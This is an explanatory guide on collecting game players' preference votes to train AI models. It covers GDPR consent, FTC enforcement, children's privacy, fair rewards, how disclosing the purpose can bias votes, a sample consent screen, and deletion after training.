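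Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about anyone who can be identified. A vote stored with a player number is normally personal data if the game company can look up the account behind it.

Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In their 2020 guidelines on consent, Europe's privacy regulators distinguish losing a bonus from losing a service. A shop can stop sending personalised discounts to a customer who withdraws consent, because the customer loses only the incentive. An app that works less well after its user refuses to share data it doesn't need has penalised the refusal. By that reasoning, a game can probably offer 20 coins for five votes if players can also earn coins in other ways, but it can't require the votes to reach the next level.

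Suppose a game company told players that their votes would improve the game's own artwork, and a year later an AI developer offers to buy the votes. Consent to one purpose doesn't cover another, so the company would have to ask players again. If it had relied on a legal ground other than consent, it would have to show that the new use was compatible with the original one, considering what players expected and how the change could affect them. That would be hard to show if the votes were used to train an unrelated company's model.

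**Training without asking.** Developers who would rather not ask for consent, especially for engagement signals such as return visits, can sometimes rely on what the GDPR calls a legitimate interest. The developer must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, people's own interests must not outweigh that aim, and people have a right to object. In Opinion 28/2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, accepted that this ground can cover training AI models, and gave weight to what people would reasonably expect. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on it to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had told users in advance and let them object. Training on intimate conversations with a companion chatbot would be much harder to justify on this ground.

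The organiser should choose one legal basis for each use of players' data and tell them which it is. Niantic Spatial's 2025 policy mentions scans under both legitimate interest and consent, so a player who wants to withdraw can't easily tell which rights apply.

In a September 2025 ruling about the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that when collecting people's data, an organisation must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. A game company should therefore tell players the name of any AI developer that will receive their data, even if the data identifies them only by number.

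In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that AI development can be a legitimate interest, with safeguards and an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve such a change, so an organiser should check the final text before relying on it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. The official template includes a question about whether they trained on data from their users, so a company may have to disclose publicly what it left vague to its players.

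### Quiet changes and deleted models in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data could be both. The FTC had applied the same principle in 2004, when it took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its policy to permit this. An organiser who has collected votes under a promise to use them for one purpose should therefore not rely on a "we may change these terms" clause to use them for another.

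The penalty can include deleting models built with the data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, and had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop its technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts and the face recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

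### Minors

American law is strictest for children under 13. Under the children's privacy rule, a company needs a parent's permission to collect personal information if its service is aimed at children or it knows a user is a child. Device identifiers can count as personal information even without a name. The rule also bars a company from making a child give more information than necessary to play a game or win a prize, so rewarding votes with coins is especially risky.

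The FTC has revised its children's privacy rule, and companies have had to comply with most of the changes since April 2026. A parent must now agree separately before a company shares a child's information with others, unless the service depends on sharing it. The FTC has said that sharing data to train AI does not qualify for that exception. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms it had built with data collected from children without proper parental permission. In Europe, the age at which children can consent for themselves to an online service ranges from 13 to 16, depending on the country.

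For most preference games, the simplest approach is to exclude everyone under 18. The game should ask for a year of birth before it mentions the reward, because a prompt like "Are you over 18? Earn 20 coins" encourages younger players to lie. Those players should have another way to earn the same coins. A minimum level, like Pokémon Go's, shows how much someone has played, not their age. If minors are excluded, a model trained on the votes will learn nothing from teenagers' tastes, and the organiser should state this in the dataset's description.

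### Whether voting is unpaid work

Julian Kücklich coined the word "playbour" in 2005 for the work of fans who modified computer games in their spare time, which made the games more valuable to their publishers. Nardi calls Pokémon Go's scanning tasks an imaginary gig economy, in which players supplied commercially valuable pictures for trinkets. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that people who supply useful data should be able to bargain for payment.

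If each of the 16,000 judgments in Armchair Commander took five seconds, the players spent about 22 hours on them. The game gave up about $8 in advertising revenue, or 36 cents for each hour. Although that would be a shockingly low wage, the players would otherwise have watched adverts for the same kind of currency, and those adverts would have earned the game no more.

The usual reply is that players get fun or free access and can leave whenever they like. An American court accepted a similar argument in 2016, when it dismissed a woman's lawsuit against Google over reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA in which users typed distorted words. She had sued because some of the words came from scans that Google wanted transcribed. The judge reasoned that typing one more word took a few seconds and that she had received a free email account.

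That reasoning doesn't apply to every volunteer. AOL's volunteers looked after its chat rooms in the 1990s in return for free or cheap accounts, and some worked set shifts and filed reports. They sued for wages, and AOL settled for $15 million in 2010. A few taps between rounds are much more like the extra word, but a game that sets quotas, trains its best players and relies on them every day is closer to AOL's arrangement.

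The freedom to leave also protects players less when they don't know what their data is for. De Hingh quit Pokémon Go because he was tired of its updates, well before he learned about the drones, and quitting didn't get his scans back. Paying everyone wouldn't fix this either. For short, optional votes, an honest notice and a fair reward seem enough. If the votes prove very valuable, the organiser could share some of the money or release the data for others to use, but it should tell players about that possibility beforehand.

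### Whether the explanation changes the votes

Telling players the purpose may change how they vote. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with a rejection leaving both with nothing. People who knew that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though this cost them money and even when only other people would face the AI. Many kept doing so in a later session, after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

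These people were apparently teaching the AI how to behave. A player might similarly choose the polite chatbot answer over the funny one because they think a chatbot should be polite. This distorts the data for a developer who wants to know what people enjoy, but may improve it for one who wants to know how people think a chatbot should act.

Knowing the purpose can also affect effort. In *Breaking monotony with meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 people online to mark objects in medical images. Those told they were marking tumour cells to help researchers were more likely to take part and marked more images, though not more accurately. Those told their work would be thrown away were less careful.

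Neither study asked people to choose between two AI outputs, so the size of the effect in a preference game is unknown. An organiser can measure part of it without hiding the purpose from anyone, by showing every player the full notice at the start and showing a random half the reminder "Your choices train an image generator" before each set of pairs. If the reminded half choose realistic pictures 58% of the time and the others 52%, the reminder has shifted choices by six percentage points. The organiser can then decide which figure to use, and should publish both.

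### A consent screen

Suppose the maker of a puzzle game wants votes on AI-generated pictures. It has agreed to share them with Northlight, an invented company that is training an image generator called Fresco. After the age check and before the first pair, players might see this:

> Choose pictures and earn coins?
>
> You'll see two AI-generated pictures at a time. Tap the one you prefer. A few pairs check that people are paying attention. The rest have no right answer.
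>
> Your choices will train and test Fresco, an AI that makes pictures. Its developer, Northlight, will get your choices, how long you took and a random player number. It won't get your name or location.
>
> You'll earn 20 coins for every five pairs, whichever pictures you pick. You can earn the same coins with a short puzzle.
>
> You can stop or delete your votes at any time in Settings. We'll leave deleted votes out of future models, but we can't take them out of one we've already trained.
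>
> ☐ Also put my choices in a public dataset in June 2027. Nobody can recall copies after that.
>
> [Choose pictures] [Play the puzzle]

A link should lead to the details that don't fit, such as the legal basis for using the data, how long each company keeps it, and whom to contact. The public dataset has its own checkbox because some players may be happy to help Northlight but not want their votes published. The box starts unticked, and players earn nothing extra for ticking it.

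The puzzle should take about as long as five pairs, so that a player who says no loses nothing. The buttons for agreeing and refusing should be the same size and on the same screen. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that removing the refusal button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Many of those extra agreements presumably came from people who would have refused if refusing had been as easy.

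The game should avoid shared bonuses like Pokémon Go's. If a team's reward needs 25 volunteers and 24 have agreed, the last player is under pressure from friends to agree. Players who withdraw should also keep the coins they have earned.

Players who agree may differ from everyone who plays the puzzle, so the organiser should record how many refuse, without storing their names. A vaguer notice would probably get more players to agree, but it wouldn't make those who agree more representative.

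Behind the screen, the data would go to these places:

| Data | Who holds them | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Link between account and player number | Game company | Until the player withdraws or the collection ends |
| Votes, times and player number | Game company and Northlight | Two years |
| Public votes, with new player numbers | Anyone | Indefinitely |
| Fresco and its reward model | Northlight | Until Northlight replaces them |

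With the new numbers, researchers can count each person's votes but can't match people to Northlight's copy by number alone. Someone with both copies might still match players by their patterns of choices, so Northlight should promise in its contract not to try. Not collecting data the model doesn't need is safer still. In Apple's *Help improve Augmented Reality Location Accuracy in Maps*, the phone picks out feature points on nearby buildings and sends no photos. A picture game likewise doesn't need its players' locations.

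The company should ask players for consent again before it adds a recipient, a purpose or a new kind of data. It should also ask again if it sells the game and the buyer wants to use the votes for something else. Using the votes to improve Fresco would not need a new request, but using them to train a chatbot or a military system would. Silence should count as a refusal. If 10,000 people voted and only 2,400 agree to the new use, the company may use only those 2,400 people's votes. They will also be an unusual group, since they still play and answered the request.

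### What deletion can mean after training

When a player withdraws, the game company can delete its copy of that player's votes and tell Northlight to do the same. Refitting a Bradley-Terry ranking without those votes takes minutes, but removing their influence from a trained model is harder, because training has spread it across parameters that also reflect everyone else's votes.

If a player withdraws consent, European law doesn't automatically require the developer to destroy the model, because withdrawal doesn't make earlier, lawful training unlawful. But the model itself may contain personal data. Under the regulators' 2024 opinion, it counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying people from it, or of extracting their data by querying it, is insignificant. A reward model that returns one score per picture will probably meet this standard, but a chatbot trained on players' conversations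 may not, because such models sometimes repeat phrases from their training data. If the training was unlawful from the start, regulators can order the company to delete the dataset or even the model.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to remove data from a model with less retraining. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. If one player withdraws, and all that player's votes are in one part, only that part's model needs retraining. This helps less as requests build up. If 20 players withdraw and their votes were assigned to parts at random, with each player's votes kept together, about nine of the ten models would need retraining. For a small reward model, it is simpler to train a new one from scratch every few months without the deleted votes.

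If Northlight used the old reward model to train Fresco, replacing the reward model will not change Fresco until Northlight retrains Fresco as well. To be truthful, Northlight's promise to players must therefore include dates. For example, it could say that votes deleted before 1 March will not affect the first version of Fresco, and that votes deleted later will be left out of the next one. The phrase "Delete my data" on its own would lead most people to expect more than this.

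Anonymity can also make data harder to delete. In 2020 Niantic promised that scans would not be tied to players' accounts, which protects privacy but makes it hard to find one person's scans later. By 2025 players could turn scanning off only "on a going-forward basis". A preference game can avoid this problem by keeping the link between accounts and player numbers in a separate, locked table, or by giving each player a deletion code.

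The organiser has to make these choices before launch. It can't look up a player's votes later if it never linked them to an account, or get fresh consent from people who have deleted the game.
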